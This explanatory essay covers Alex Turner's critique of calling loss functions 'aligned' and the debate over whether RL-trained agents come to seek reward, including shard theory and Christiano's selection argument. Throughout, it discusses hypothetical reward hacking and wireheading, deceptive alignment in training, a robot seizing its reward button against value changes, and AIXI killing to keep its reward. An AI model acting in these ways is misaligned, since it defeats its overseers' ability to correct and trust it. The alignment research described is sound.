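# Alex Turner's "Four usages of 'loss' in AI" and the debate over whether trained agents pursue reward

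## The four usages of "loss" that Turner separates

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, published the short essay "Four usages of 'loss' in AI" on 2 October 2022. Alignment researchers study how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, and they often write about the loss function, the rule that scores a model's output during training. Turner complained that his colleagues used "loss" for four things: a computation run on a machine, a mathematical object, a stand-in for what the designers want, and something a trained system might itself care about. He wanted them to keep the first two usages, stop calling a loss function "aligned" with a goal, and spell out what they mean when they describe an agent as wanting low loss. His argument about vocabulary bears on the practical question of what a capable AI system will try to do after training.

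### How a loss changes a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes training as a loop. The model makes a guess, and the program calculates the error in the guess (the loss). It then calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop repeats.

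Take a network that reads handwritten digits. For each picture it outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. The usual loss for this job is cross-entropy, which for a picture with a known label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gave to the right digit:

loss = −ln(*p*)

If the picture shows a 7 and the network gives 7 a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. If it gives 7 a probability of only 0.1, the same as a random guess among ten digits, the loss is about 2.30. The loss is zero when the network gives 7 a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

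The network never receives the number 2.30 as an input. Training uses only the derivatives of the loss to update the network. The derivative with respect to the network's raw score for the right digit is *p* − 1, which is −0.2 for the good guess and −0.9 for the bad one, so the bad guess pushes that score up four and a half times as hard. Adding 5 to every loss would produce the same network, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

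In reinforcement learning, the program scores the model's actions with a number called reward. Unlike with loss, higher is better, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers call the network a policy when they regard it as a rule for choosing actions. Turner wrote his essay about loss but added that its lessons apply to reward too. The essay supports his better-known claim, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes an agent without automatically becoming its goal.

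### The computation and the idealization

Turner's example of physical loss is "The loss function updated my network." This describes events at a particular place and time. Someone wrote a line of code such as `loss_fn = torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss()`, a chip did the calculations, and successive loss values changed the parameters during training.

Mathematical loss is the usage in statements like "The loss function is a smooth function of the prediction distribution." Turner illustrates it with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the idealized problem, each picture is a point in a space of 28 × 28 real numbers and has a true label, and cross-entropy is a function of that label and the predicted probabilities. Learning theorists prove results about objects like these. Turner writes that the idealization "casts a shadow into your computer" through the code.

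The physical loss usually matches the mathematical one closely enough that nobody needs to distinguish them. PyTorch's manual page for *CrossEntropyLoss*, the function in the line Turner quotes, contains an example where it doesn't. The function accepts a probability for each class in place of a single right answer, but PyTorch does not check that these values lie between zero and one or add up to one. The example uses random numbers, some of them negative, with one row that sums to 2.84. The code returns a loss of 4.64 and no error message. Because the labels are not a probability distribution, this number is not a cross-entropy in the mathematical sense, but it is still a physical loss that would train a network, though not usefully.

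Turner keeps both senses. His objections start when people use "loss" for what somebody wants.

### A loss "aligned with" good novels

Suppose a colleague announces a loss function that is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. Turner asks what this should lead him to expect, and he offers three candidates:

- The agent can get a low physical loss only if it has, as a matter of fact, written a good novel.
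- In some mathematical idealization of the problem, the loss reaches its minimum only when the agent outputs the kind of text that good novels contain. (In *which* idealization, Turner wants to know.)
- If engineers train a network on this loss in a particular setup, they get a language model that people can easily prompt to write good novels.

A made-up example shows the difference between idealized and physical loss. Suppose the loss comes from a panel of discerning readers who score each manuscript, and the program keeps their scores in a file. The claim that only a good novel minimizes the loss is true in the idealization, where the score depends on the text alone. It is false of the physical loss, because an agent that can write to the file can get the same result with a blank page.

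If the file is locked and training starts from a network that produces random characters, the readers give every manuscript the lowest score. No change to the parameters looks better than any other, so the network learns nothing. Training fails to produce a novelist even though only a good novel would earn a low loss, both on paper and on the machine.

The library case is the hardest to describe in the older terms. Engineers train a network to predict the next word of everything on the shelves. It gets a low loss by predicting bad prose as well as good, without having to write a novel, so neither claim about what earns a low loss holds. But language models start out with roughly this kind of training, and a person may well get a decent novel from the result. The best available way to get a good novel could therefore be to train on a loss function that nobody would call "aligned with" good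 novels.

Turner argues that loss functions, as parts of a training process, change the network's cognition but do not directly encode goals. He writes that calling a loss function aligned "encourages bad habits of thought at best, and is nonsensical at worst".

The habit comes from a respectable source, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers what happens when training produces a model that "is itself doing optimization", as Evan Hubinger later put it on the podcast AXRP (2021). It calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects models, and the mesa-objective is the criterion by which the model selects its own outputs. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training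 is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for the doors or for whatever is red, since either behavior would have earned full reward in training.

If the agent goes for red things, inner alignment has failed, because the model's objective does not match the one that training scored. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the objective that training scores and what the programmers had in mind. Turner quotes the paper's summary, which defines outer alignment as "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal" and inner alignment as "aligning the mesa-objective of a mesa-optimizer with the specified loss function". He reports that he has trouble understanding it. If someone told him they had achieved both, he could not tell from the definition what he would see in the file containing the loss function, or what kind of thinking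 he would find in the network, given good enough tools for reading its internals.

Two different agents match "1 for reaching a door" in every ordinary maze. One wants to reach doors, and the other wants the number 1 to appear as its reward. The second agent would also walk to the blue doors, at least until it found a quicker way to produce the number. The example seems clear because the reader has already assumed one reading of the objective, in which the inner-aligned agent is the one that goes for doors.

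The same problem arises with real systems. Turner cites a forum thread, *[Probably a noob question]*, that tries to state the base objective of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The objective could be to predict the next word, to predict it assuming the text is typical of the internet in 2019, or to predict it assuming the text is a random sample from the training data. The last best fits what OpenAI did, but it leaves GPT-3's performance undefined on any prompt from outside that data, so by definition GPT-3 cannot fail at inner alignment. A reply, evidently Hubinger's, calls this the wrong question and suggests asking for GPT-3's training story instead.

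### A goal and a rationale

Turner recommends replacing talk of aligned loss functions with Hubinger's idea of a training story, which has two components. The training goal describes the model the designers want, including how it works inside and not just how it scores. The training rationale is their reason for believing that this training process will produce that model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) also uses these two components to set out its safety proposal.

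For the novelist, the goal might be a network that predicts how readers will react to each scene and uses those predictions to choose its sentences, without regard to how anyone will score the manuscript. The rationale might be that training on a large amount of fiction builds a good model of readers, and that the later scores come from people whose judgments the network cannot alter. Either claim could be false, and a critic can see what to challenge. The loss function appears only in the rationale, alongside the data and the architecture, and the question of whether it "represents" good novels does not arise.

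Hubinger kept the older terms. In the thread, he defends outer and inner alignment as good vocabulary for cases where the designers want a model that optimizes a specified objective. But he says that with language models they usually want one that generalizes in some better way than by pursuing low cross-entropy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* still has a chapter on each kind of alignment.

The thread's author liked training stories but worried that they let a developer offer a sophisticated version of "it does what I meant". Under the old scheme, the developer has to face the fact that outer alignment is unsolved, because any philosopher can find a difference between the programmed objective and human values. The worry seems fair, since a rationale is only as good as the evidence about how training shapes networks, and a vague rationale is no better than a vague claim that a system is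 "aligned". Turner's approach does make the vagueness easier to spot.

Turner soon went further. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the research centre that lists him as one of its own, summarizes a later essay in which he attacks the whole strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function and then getting the AI to care only about that. The term "outer alignment" is still in use. LessWrong's *Outer Alignment*, a wiki entry on the forum where much of this debate takes place, explains it by asking whether the loss function is aligned with its designers' intended goal.

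### An agent that wants low loss

Turner is more lenient about "the agent wants to minimize its loss", which he accepts as shorthand if the speaker says which kind of wanting they mean. The agent might care about the loss register, the place in memory where the program writes the latest loss. It would then estimate the register's future values, discount the later ones, and somehow choose its plans accordingly. Or it might care about making predictions that match the labels, and weigh its mistakes the way cross-entropy does. Turner allows for other possibilities too.

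Suppose the digit reader can make plans. It has a thousand pictures left to label and is averaging a loss of 0.22. It discovers a command that will hold the register at zero permanently, but the command uses so much memory that the agent will have to guess blindly from then on. An agent that aims to lower the register's value compares 0 with 0.22 and runs the command. An agent that aims to predict correctly compares its current 0.22 with the 2.30 that blind guessing would average if the loss were measured correctly, and doesn't run the command. If they were instead offered a repair that improves accuracy but jams the register at 5, the first agent would refuse it and the second would accept.

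Until such an option appears, the two agents can give the same answers to every picture, and their training logs can be identical. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* makes this point formally for an idealized agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to signal that they like some state of the world, it may conclude that they liked sending the reward, and no observation can refute that. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws the same distinction for an agent that learns to summarize text, separating writing better summaries from taking control of the measurement so that it reports better scores. Hubinger and colleagues likewise list "an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss" and "an agent maximizing long-run predictive accuracy" as separate possibilities for what a large language model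 might be doing internally, alongside a loose collection of heuristics and several others.

Turner also cautions that even if an agent does care about low loss, that caring is a feature of how the network makes decisions, separate from the loss computation that updates the network. Engineers can switch off the loss code when training ends, and the agent may go on wanting whatever it wanted before.

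Much of this comes from Leo Gao's September 2022 post "Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization", which Turner quotes at length. Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Gao starts from the fact that a real agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on. The computer it runs on, its sensors and the code that calculates its reward are all in that world too. Traditional models of rational action, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them, place the agent outside its environment.

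Many different policies can then earn a high score. One changes the world as the designers intended. Another rewrites the reward function to return bigger numbers, another overwrites the register that holds the output, and another makes a particular transistor misfire. Gao argues that each of them aims for some state of the outside world, such as a large number in a certain register. He thinks there is no answer to which of them cares about *reward*, because an embedded agent has no well-defined reward channel. Saying that they all aim to be the policy that the training algorithm picks next doesn't solve this, because that is also a preference about the world rather than about reward.

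Gao claims that a policy in an embedded setting *cannot* care about reward. The list of candidates supports only the weaker claim that "cares about reward" has several possible meanings and that the speaker has to choose one. Turner agreed with the post "under certain definitions of 'reward'", and in the loss essay he describes the phrase as underdefined, which is about right.

Gao insists that none of this makes wireheading impossible. A policy that values a large number in the register will overwrite the register, whether or not anyone describes it as wanting reward. His follow-up post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, distinguishes some of the behaviours that people call wireheading. In specification gaming, the agent arranges the world so that the reward function gives a high value in a way its creators did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might sweep the dirt under the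 rug. In input tampering, the agent interferes with what the reward function receives, such as by taping a photograph of a clean room over the camera. Gao says that whether training produces a policy that wireheads depends on how powerful the training algorithm is, how easy wireheading is for a policy to carry out, and which kinds of policy the algorithm tends to find first.

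## Turner's case that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to "maximize a numerical reward signal". Many researchers concluded that a capable enough agent trained this way would try to get as much reward as it could, by seizing the source of the reward if necessary. Turner had written his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning and had believed this himself. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in July 2022, he argued that it doesn't follow. Looking back in December 2025, he separated three claims in that essay:

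- Reward is not an agent's target by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily try to optimize the reward signal.

"Four usages" argues for the claim about representing goals, but discusses loss instead of reward. The claim about what trained systems will try to do is a prediction, and it could be false even if the other two claims are true. Of the three claims, it matters most to anyone worried about what a capable AI will do.

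### One update, worked through

Turner had in mind policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly after seeing how much reward its actions earned. Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the simplest version, an algorithm called REINFORCE:

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of ln π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and the learning rate sets the step size.

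For example, a policy might have two actions, A and B, and one adjustable score for each. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Both scores start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. The agent chooses A and gets a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, and the gradient is 0.5 for A's score and −0.5 for B's, so A's score rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B's falls by the same amount. This raises the probability of A to about 0.62, whereas a reward of 2 would have raised it to 0.73. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, because the update is multiplied by the reward.

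This policy consists of two numbers, so it has nowhere to keep a belief about reward or a desire for it. The reward scaled one update and then disappeared. Yet if the loop runs long enough, the policy gets good at earning reward because, as Van Roy shows, the updates on average point in the direction that raises average reward. So it is fair to say that the *algorithm* climbs towards reward. Turner's claim about definitions requires only that whether the policy aims at reward is a separate question.

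Engineers often subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average of past rewards. Van Roy illustrates this with two actions that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.96 and 0.94. Without a baseline, nearly every choice makes the chosen action more likely, even when it is the worse one, and the policy fluctuates widely. Subtracting the running average fixes this without changing the average direction of the updates. In the example with A and B, a reward of 0 with a baseline of 0.5 would lower the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.44. The same reward can therefore leave a policy unchanged or make an action less likely, depending on how the rest of the program uses it.

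The formula doesn't show which concepts an update strengthens, because there are many ways to make an action more likely in a network with millions of parameters. If a robot picked up some trash because it recognized the trash, the update might strengthen that recognition, but if it was expecting a reward, the update might strengthen its interest in reward. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he corrected this, because it isn't true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He still thinks that learning tends to follow concepts the network already has. For example, an animal that runs from wolves and gets a fright from a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals. This is an empirical claim about neural networks that could be wrong, and much of his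 prediction depends on it.

### A chisel that need not look like the statue

In December 2022 Turner published *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, the essay behind CHAI's notice. He had promised a critique of that decomposition in a reply to a comment under "Four usages of 'loss' in AI". In the essay's central metaphor, a loss function is a chisel that carves ways of thinking into a network. The loss function doesn't have to resemble the thinking it produces, just as a sculptor's chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

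Turner gives the example of a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. At first the trainer gives the dog a treat whenever it lifts its front paws off the ground. The trainer does this because of the behaviour it leads to later, not because lifted paws are particularly interesting. Engineers do the same with AI and call it reward shaping. Someone who inferred the trainer's goals from the schedule of treats would get them wrong.

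In July, Turner concluded that reward is "not an optimization target at all". He later softened this to say that reward does not automatically describe the trained AI's values, and the dog example supports only this weaker claim. Sometimes a reward describes the designer's goal very well. In chess, for example, a program can check who won, and Turner agrees that designers should simply reward winning.

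Turner's main objection is to making an AI care only about its loss function. Suppose engineers want diamonds and build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. If they fully succeed in making the AI care only about the grader's output, it will not care about diamonds and will search for plans that the grader overrates. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader can be fooled by inputs that have nothing to do with what it was meant to grade, so the engineers would have to defend it against the AI they built. He would rather train an AI to care about diamonds, with high evaluations as a side effect. Similarly, someone choosing between plans for the evening picks the one that seems most fun because they want to have fun, not because they want to rate a plan highly.

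In an appendix, he adds that even a perfect grader has to compute its score on a machine, which the agent could alter, as in Gao's examples. A penalty for tampering doesn't help much, since the agent is penalized for only a few steps and receives the inflated score from then on. This is a good reason not to build an agent that cares about the score, but a much weaker reason not to use the score in training, provided the agent comes to care about something else.

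The disagreement with Hubinger is smaller than the essay's title suggests. Hubinger had privately given Turner a looser definition, on which a reward for gold coins describes the model one hopes to get, one that cares about gold coins. Turner imagines a trainer who watches an agent through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it touches a coin. The agent could fool the trainer by putting a convincing display in front of the glass, but if it wants coins, it has no reason to. Turner found Hubinger's definition "pretty lax" and compatible with his own views. He then wrote a dialogue between the two of them, which Hubinger accepted as a reasonable picture of his own position. In it, Hubinger's character still worries about the display, because training may have to rule out agents that want any metal disk or that deceive the trainer, and a reward that is easy to fool won't do that.

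### Pizza and the reward button

Turner uses an example about pizza to explain why he thinks agents won't pursue reward. You go out with friends after work and take a bite of a slice. The taste triggers reward in your brain, and credit assignment, the process that identifies which earlier thoughts and decisions led to the reward, makes those more likely next time. You may have been thinking that it would be fun to see your friends, or that the pizza shop was nearby. Credit assignment strengthens those thoughts, but it can't strengthen a thought about reward if you weren't having one.

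If you had instead walked in thinking about how the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and enough evenings like this would make you care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that an agent could become a reward optimizer this way. He thinks the most direct way to become one is to already be making decisions for the sake of reward, and he sees no reason to assume that a new agent does so. Writing as TurnTrout, he later objected when researchers compared an AI with people who want money, because those people want the money from the start, whereas the AI is at first only updated by the reward.

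His other example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Turner calls the button a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". The robot eventually works out that the button changes how it thinks, and it considers pressing the button itself. This would make it more inclined to press the button in future. But past training has built up its interest in trash, so it has no obvious reason to want that change. If it cares about clean floors, it can foresee that a robot obsessed with the button would leave the trash where it is.

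The example is persuasive about a robot that has never pressed the button. If the robot bumps into the button before it understands anything, the update will make it press the button again. Turner's answer is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. That is sensible, but the result then depends on how the engineers run the training. His collaborator Quintin Pope also pointed out that the robot might seize the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the trainer loses control of the button in either case.

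### Why guarantees of convergence don't settle it

Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices: it reliably chooses reward with the task undone over the task done without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward anywhere. Suppose action A is putting trash away, for a reward of 1, and action B is pressing the button, for a reward of 10. Given enough tries, the two-number policy will learn to press the button. Mathematicians can prove results like this for the simple setting in which an agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of actions. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the guarantee of reaching the best policy to arbitrary learning rates. So the arithmetic of the update can't establish Turner's prediction by itself, and he needs a reason why such theorems don't apply to real agents.

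Turner uses the example of value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of how much future reward each situation offers. Each pass updates an entry using the entries for neighbouring situations, so a large reward far away gradually raises the value of everything that leads to it. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding to take. After enough passes, you would cross the world to take it if you followed the table. If reward were guaranteed to become your target, Turner says, your own learning algorithm could force you to become an addict.

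People can avoid this because they don't try everything. An AI that took every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody will build a general agent that explores like that. An agent that never tries seizing its reward is never reinforced for doing so. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit". He also points out that an agent able to set its own learning rate to zero would break the theorems' assumptions.

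He is right that the theorems guarantee nothing about such agents, but "even in spirit" is too strong. The argument fits a robot that has only one lifetime in which to learn. A language model trains on huge numbers of separate episodes, and a disastrous action in one usually ruins only that episode. The model can therefore stumble on many strange ways to earn reward and be reinforced for them. An agent that reasons well might also work out what the button does without pressing it.

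In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and its popular relative PPO. "Model-free" means that the training algorithm doesn't use a model of the world to search for high-reward plans. This still covers a lot of current practice, since, as Van Roy says, engineers train today's language models with versions of REINFORCE. It leaves out designs that explicitly search for reward. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would take over its reward signal and kill anyone in the way, but he doesn't think real training produces anything like it. For designs in between, he suspects that whether the agent pursues reward depends on how much of its thinking while running consists of search.

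### Shards

Shard theory, which Turner and Pope developed in 2022, is their answer to what agents come to want if not reward. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects essays on it, including the one on reward. The theory started as an account of people. Past reinforcement builds shards, which are influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. In the example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), seeing a friend smile activates the reward centre in a person's brain. Credit assignment then strengthens whatever led to the smile, such as telling a joke or deciding to meet up. After many such moments, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve friends whenever friends are relevant.

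On this view, an agent has many values, or shards, that jointly influence its plans. Someone who likes both apples and bananas drives to one shop and buys both. Once shards can respond to predictions about the future, they may also lead the agent to preserve them, as when the trash robot leaves the button alone. But this doesn't protect every shard. Turner imagines having a shard for avoiding spiders that is active only when he sees one. Based on his other values, he decides that the fear is silly and signs up for exposure therapy. The spider shard doesn't affect the decision because it isn't active at the time.

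Turner relies heavily on human evidence. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade does so because past reinforcement made him care about his friends, not to maximize a signal in his brain. This is reasonable evidence that reinforcement *can* produce values about the world. But other human examples fit his case less well. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward, that choice would fit his own definition of a reward optimizer, at least for pizza. He replies that he doesn't know how pleasure and reward are related. He also recounts a case from a 1986 journal article. A woman with an electrode in her brain spent whole days stimulating herself and neglected her family for two years, though she presumably had plenty of other shards when she first pressed the button.

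In the December essay, Turner had said he would become more pessimistic if his way of thinking hadn't led to any experimentally confirmed insights within about a year. His group's main early attempt at such an insight was *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), published that October. The group studied a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

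The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. They predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork in the path. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps to reach it, as if seeing the cheese nearby set off the pursuit. They also found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese. By changing one of 32,768 activations, they could often send the network to a place they chose, though not to every place in the maze.

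These results fit the idea of goals that depend on context, and the eleven-point improvement in accuracy is modest but real. They don't show whether agents seek reward, because the network never had to choose between the cheese and the reward signal in the mazes. It also turned out to matter that the network had only 3.5 million parameters and hadn't been trained on any text.

### What a language model knows before reinforcement begins

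In 2022 Turner argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if thoughts about reward were present early in training, before other values took hold. An untrained agent knows nothing about reward, so it can't have such thoughts. Children likewise come to love their friends long before they hear that the brain has a reward system. When an imagined critic asked why an early agent wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward", Turner replied that it had no more reason to think that than to think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue".

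By December 2025, Turner no longer endorsed this argument. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it about AI systems that want reward. The model therefore already has the concept of reward, and if it thinks about reward while doing well at a task, training can strengthen that thought. As in the pizza example, this could build a shard that seeks reward. The blue wall is also no longer a fair comparison, because the training text will include many discussions of AI and reward but hardly any of AI and blue walls.

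Turner said that he hadn't understood language models well in 2022 and had been picturing a robot with a button, though he had written at the time that he hadn't analysed what happens when engineers start from a pretrained language model. He now gives two more reasons for concern. Models may learn the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and later apply it to themselves. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He stands by his claims about definitions and about what reward functions represent. He now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

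## The case for aligned loss functions and for expecting reward-seeking

Many of the researchers whose vocabulary Turner criticized replied in the comments under his essays. Some defended the idea that a reward can represent a goal, and others said they had long known that an agent need not want its reward. The most serious objection was to his prediction about what trained systems will try to do. Critics argued that training should favour a policy that works out what earns reward, because it should do better in training than one that simply tries to do the task.

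### Paying for the wrong thing

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, agreed with part of "Four usages". When people ask him whether the brain circuit that rewards sweet tastes "wants" us to eat sweet food or only to taste something sweet, he answers that it is a simple circuit and doesn't want anything. But a programmer who writes a reward function does have something in mind. She may hope for an AI that tries to do X and get one that tries to do something else. If the reward depends only on the AI's outward behaviour, Byrnes sees two ways this could have happened. Either the AI was rewarded for doing the wrong thing (or punished for doing the right thing), or it did the right thing for the wrong reasons.

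Byrnes calls rewarding the wrong behaviour a failure of outer alignment, and rewarding the right behaviour done from the wrong motive a failure of inner alignment. In this sense, a reward function represents the programmer's intention well if it seldom rewards the wrong behaviour. No other reward function based on behaviour could do better, because it would sometimes reward something other than the intended behaviour. The AI might still pick up the wrong motives, but fixing that would require changing something else, such as the training environment.

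Turner answered that plainer words are enough. He would replace "outer alignment failure" with "bad action rewarded", which describes what happened. He replaced "inner alignment failure" with "undesired inner cognition reinforced when superficially good action performed", though he admitted this phrase needed shortening.

He didn't dispute the distinction. Byrnes's definition of outer alignment also avoids most of the complaints in "Four usages", since anyone can check it against a record of what the agent did and what reward it got. Byrnes later endorsed the title of Turner's essay about two extremely hard problems, because he doesn't think engineers should look for separate solutions to outer and inner alignment. They disagree mostly about which words to use.

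### Is tic-tac-toe an unsolved problem?

Hubinger uses a much more demanding definition, outer alignment "at optimum", under which an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. He counts the ways of hacking a loss function as part of its specification, so if a model improves its score by exploiting a security hole in the training computer, outer alignment has failed.

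One commenter gave Turner tic-tac-toe as an example of a reward that captures what somebody wants. The reward is 1 if X wins, −1 if O wins and 0 on every other turn, and the person wants X to win in as few turns as possible. Turner accepted this for the abstract game but not for a program running on a real computer. An optimal model on a real computer could set its own reward to 1 or repeatedly show itself a winning board. Another optimal model could play perfectly in training and then kill everyone. Aligning a tic-tac-toe player is therefore an unsolved problem by Hubinger's definition, even though in practice anyone can train a model to play the game.

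Turner is right that this makes the definition a poor guide to what training will produce. It may still be useful as a worst-case standard for systems capable enough to hack their own training.

The example also has a flaw that supports Turner's argument. X gets a reward of 1 whether it wins on its third move or its fifth, so the reward function doesn't favour quick wins. If the training program discounts later rewards by 10% per move, then from X's opening move a win on the third move is worth 0.81 and a win on the fifth is worth 0.66, so training favours the quicker win. That preference comes from the discount rate, which is in a different part of the program from the reward function.

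Turner's case against saying that a loss function "captures what I want" is weaker for a digit classifier. The commenter imagined a function that correctly labels every possible 96 × 96 pixel image. Turner agreed that using this function as the classifier would produce exactly the desired behaviour. That seems a reasonable sense of "captures what I want", at least when people only want the right output. Turner objected that a desire is a different type of thing from a loss function, but when the commenter asked what type of thing a desire is, Turner said he didn't know.

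In the comments on "Four usages", another commenter defended vague terms as names for problems that nobody understands yet. They didn't know what alignment means and wanted a word for the thing they were confused about. Turner didn't object to naming a confusion, but he objected to "outer" and "inner" alignment because using them assumes that the problem divides into those two parts. The commenter then admitted that they rarely used the two terms and had resolved few confusions with them.

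### Who knew already

In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, a co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization" wrote that the 2019 paper already contained the essay's basic point. Turner objected that the paper calls reward the "base objective". The co-author asked what difference that makes. Two people could agree about everything that happens inside the computer, including that reward affects the model only by reinforcing some of its computations and doesn't encode the model's goal, and still disagree about whether reward is an objective.

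The co-author also pointed to the paper's account of deception, in which a model behaves well during training so that training won't change its real goal. That account makes no sense if a model automatically wants its reward. This is good evidence that the team understood the point, though the co-author conceded that they might not have conveyed it to readers, some of whom still believed in implausible wireheading scenarios.

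Hubinger thought that by 2022 most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction. Turner replied that he was still explaining it every week, and that a senior researcher had made the mistake in private correspondence and acknowledged it. Another researcher also often had to explain the point, but suggested that people do understand it and haven't applied it to some of their other reasoning about alignment, which would explain both Hubinger's impression and Turner's experience. Turner later reread "Utility ≠ Reward", an older essay that distinguishes being optimized by a reward from optimizing for it, and gave his predecessors more credit.

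Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had already written that objective functions are powerful because they shape an agent's motivations, not because they define them. But he thought Turner overcorrected by telling researchers to stop worrying about outer objectives. Better rewards are one of the few tools researchers have for shaping what an agent wants. If engineers reward an agent for lying, they will probably get a less honest agent, and they can predict this without a complete theory of how networks learn.

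Turner agreed about obvious cases like this one. He was less sure about amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge an agent's work, because he didn't know which rewards produce which motives. Ngo answered that the assistants could help catch more lies. Ngo's argument is stronger, because uncertainty about how rewards shape motives is no reason to keep rewarding behaviour that nobody wants.

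One commenter proposed that people stop talking about "the agent's" optimization target and separate the target of the training algorithm from the target of the policy. Biologists can likewise say that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness without believing that people do. Turner had accused a well-known paper, "Reward is enough", of an obvious error on this point. After the commenter challenged him, he reread the paper, found that he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew the accusation. The proposal would settle most of the quarrel about words, but not the question of how often a training algorithm that optimizes for reward will produce a policy that does too.

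### Does training select for reward-seekers?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), expects trained systems to become reward-seeking over time. Gradient descent finds policies that earn a lot of reward. A system that understands the world well can earn more by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, because the actions that best complete the task are sometimes not the ones that earn the most reward. Christiano considers this a strong reason to expect training to find the policy that aims at reward.

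Turner had already answered a simpler version of this selection argument in his essay. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal. If the goal is also the only red object around, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner also pointed to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about many other things.

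Christiano replied that this works only if reward and task completion match almost perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another commenter gave the example of an AI that learns from human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

Suppose a coding agent trains on 100 tasks and gets a reward of 1 for each task where its code passes automatic tests, and 0 otherwise. If the tests are all correct, an agent that tries to write good code and an agent that tries to pass the tests both average 1.00, so selecting for reward doesn't favor either. Now suppose ten of the tasks have faulty tests that reject good code and accept a particular wrong answer. The agent that tries to write good code then averages 0.90, while the one that tries to pass the tests still averages 1.00. Turner's symmetry no longer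 holds, because good code is now neither necessary nor sufficient for reward.

But an agent that tries to write good code, and never thinks about reward, could also average 1.00 if it had picked up ten bad habits, one for each faulty test. Selection on score would then not favor the test-passer. The test-passer would score higher on a new faulty test, for which the other agent has no habit. The selection argument therefore gets stronger as training gets more varied and as models get better at predicting their graders.

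Whether training reinforces an exploit also depends on how often the agent tries it. A training run of a million attempts will reinforce an exploit about 100 times if the agent tries it once in 10,000 attempts, but probably never if the agent tries it once in a billion. Christiano argued that an agent doesn't need unusual exploration to find cases where reward doesn't match the task. He is right about everyday grading mistakes, which an agent runs into just by doing its work, but an agent will much more rarely try to take over the computer that calculates the reward.

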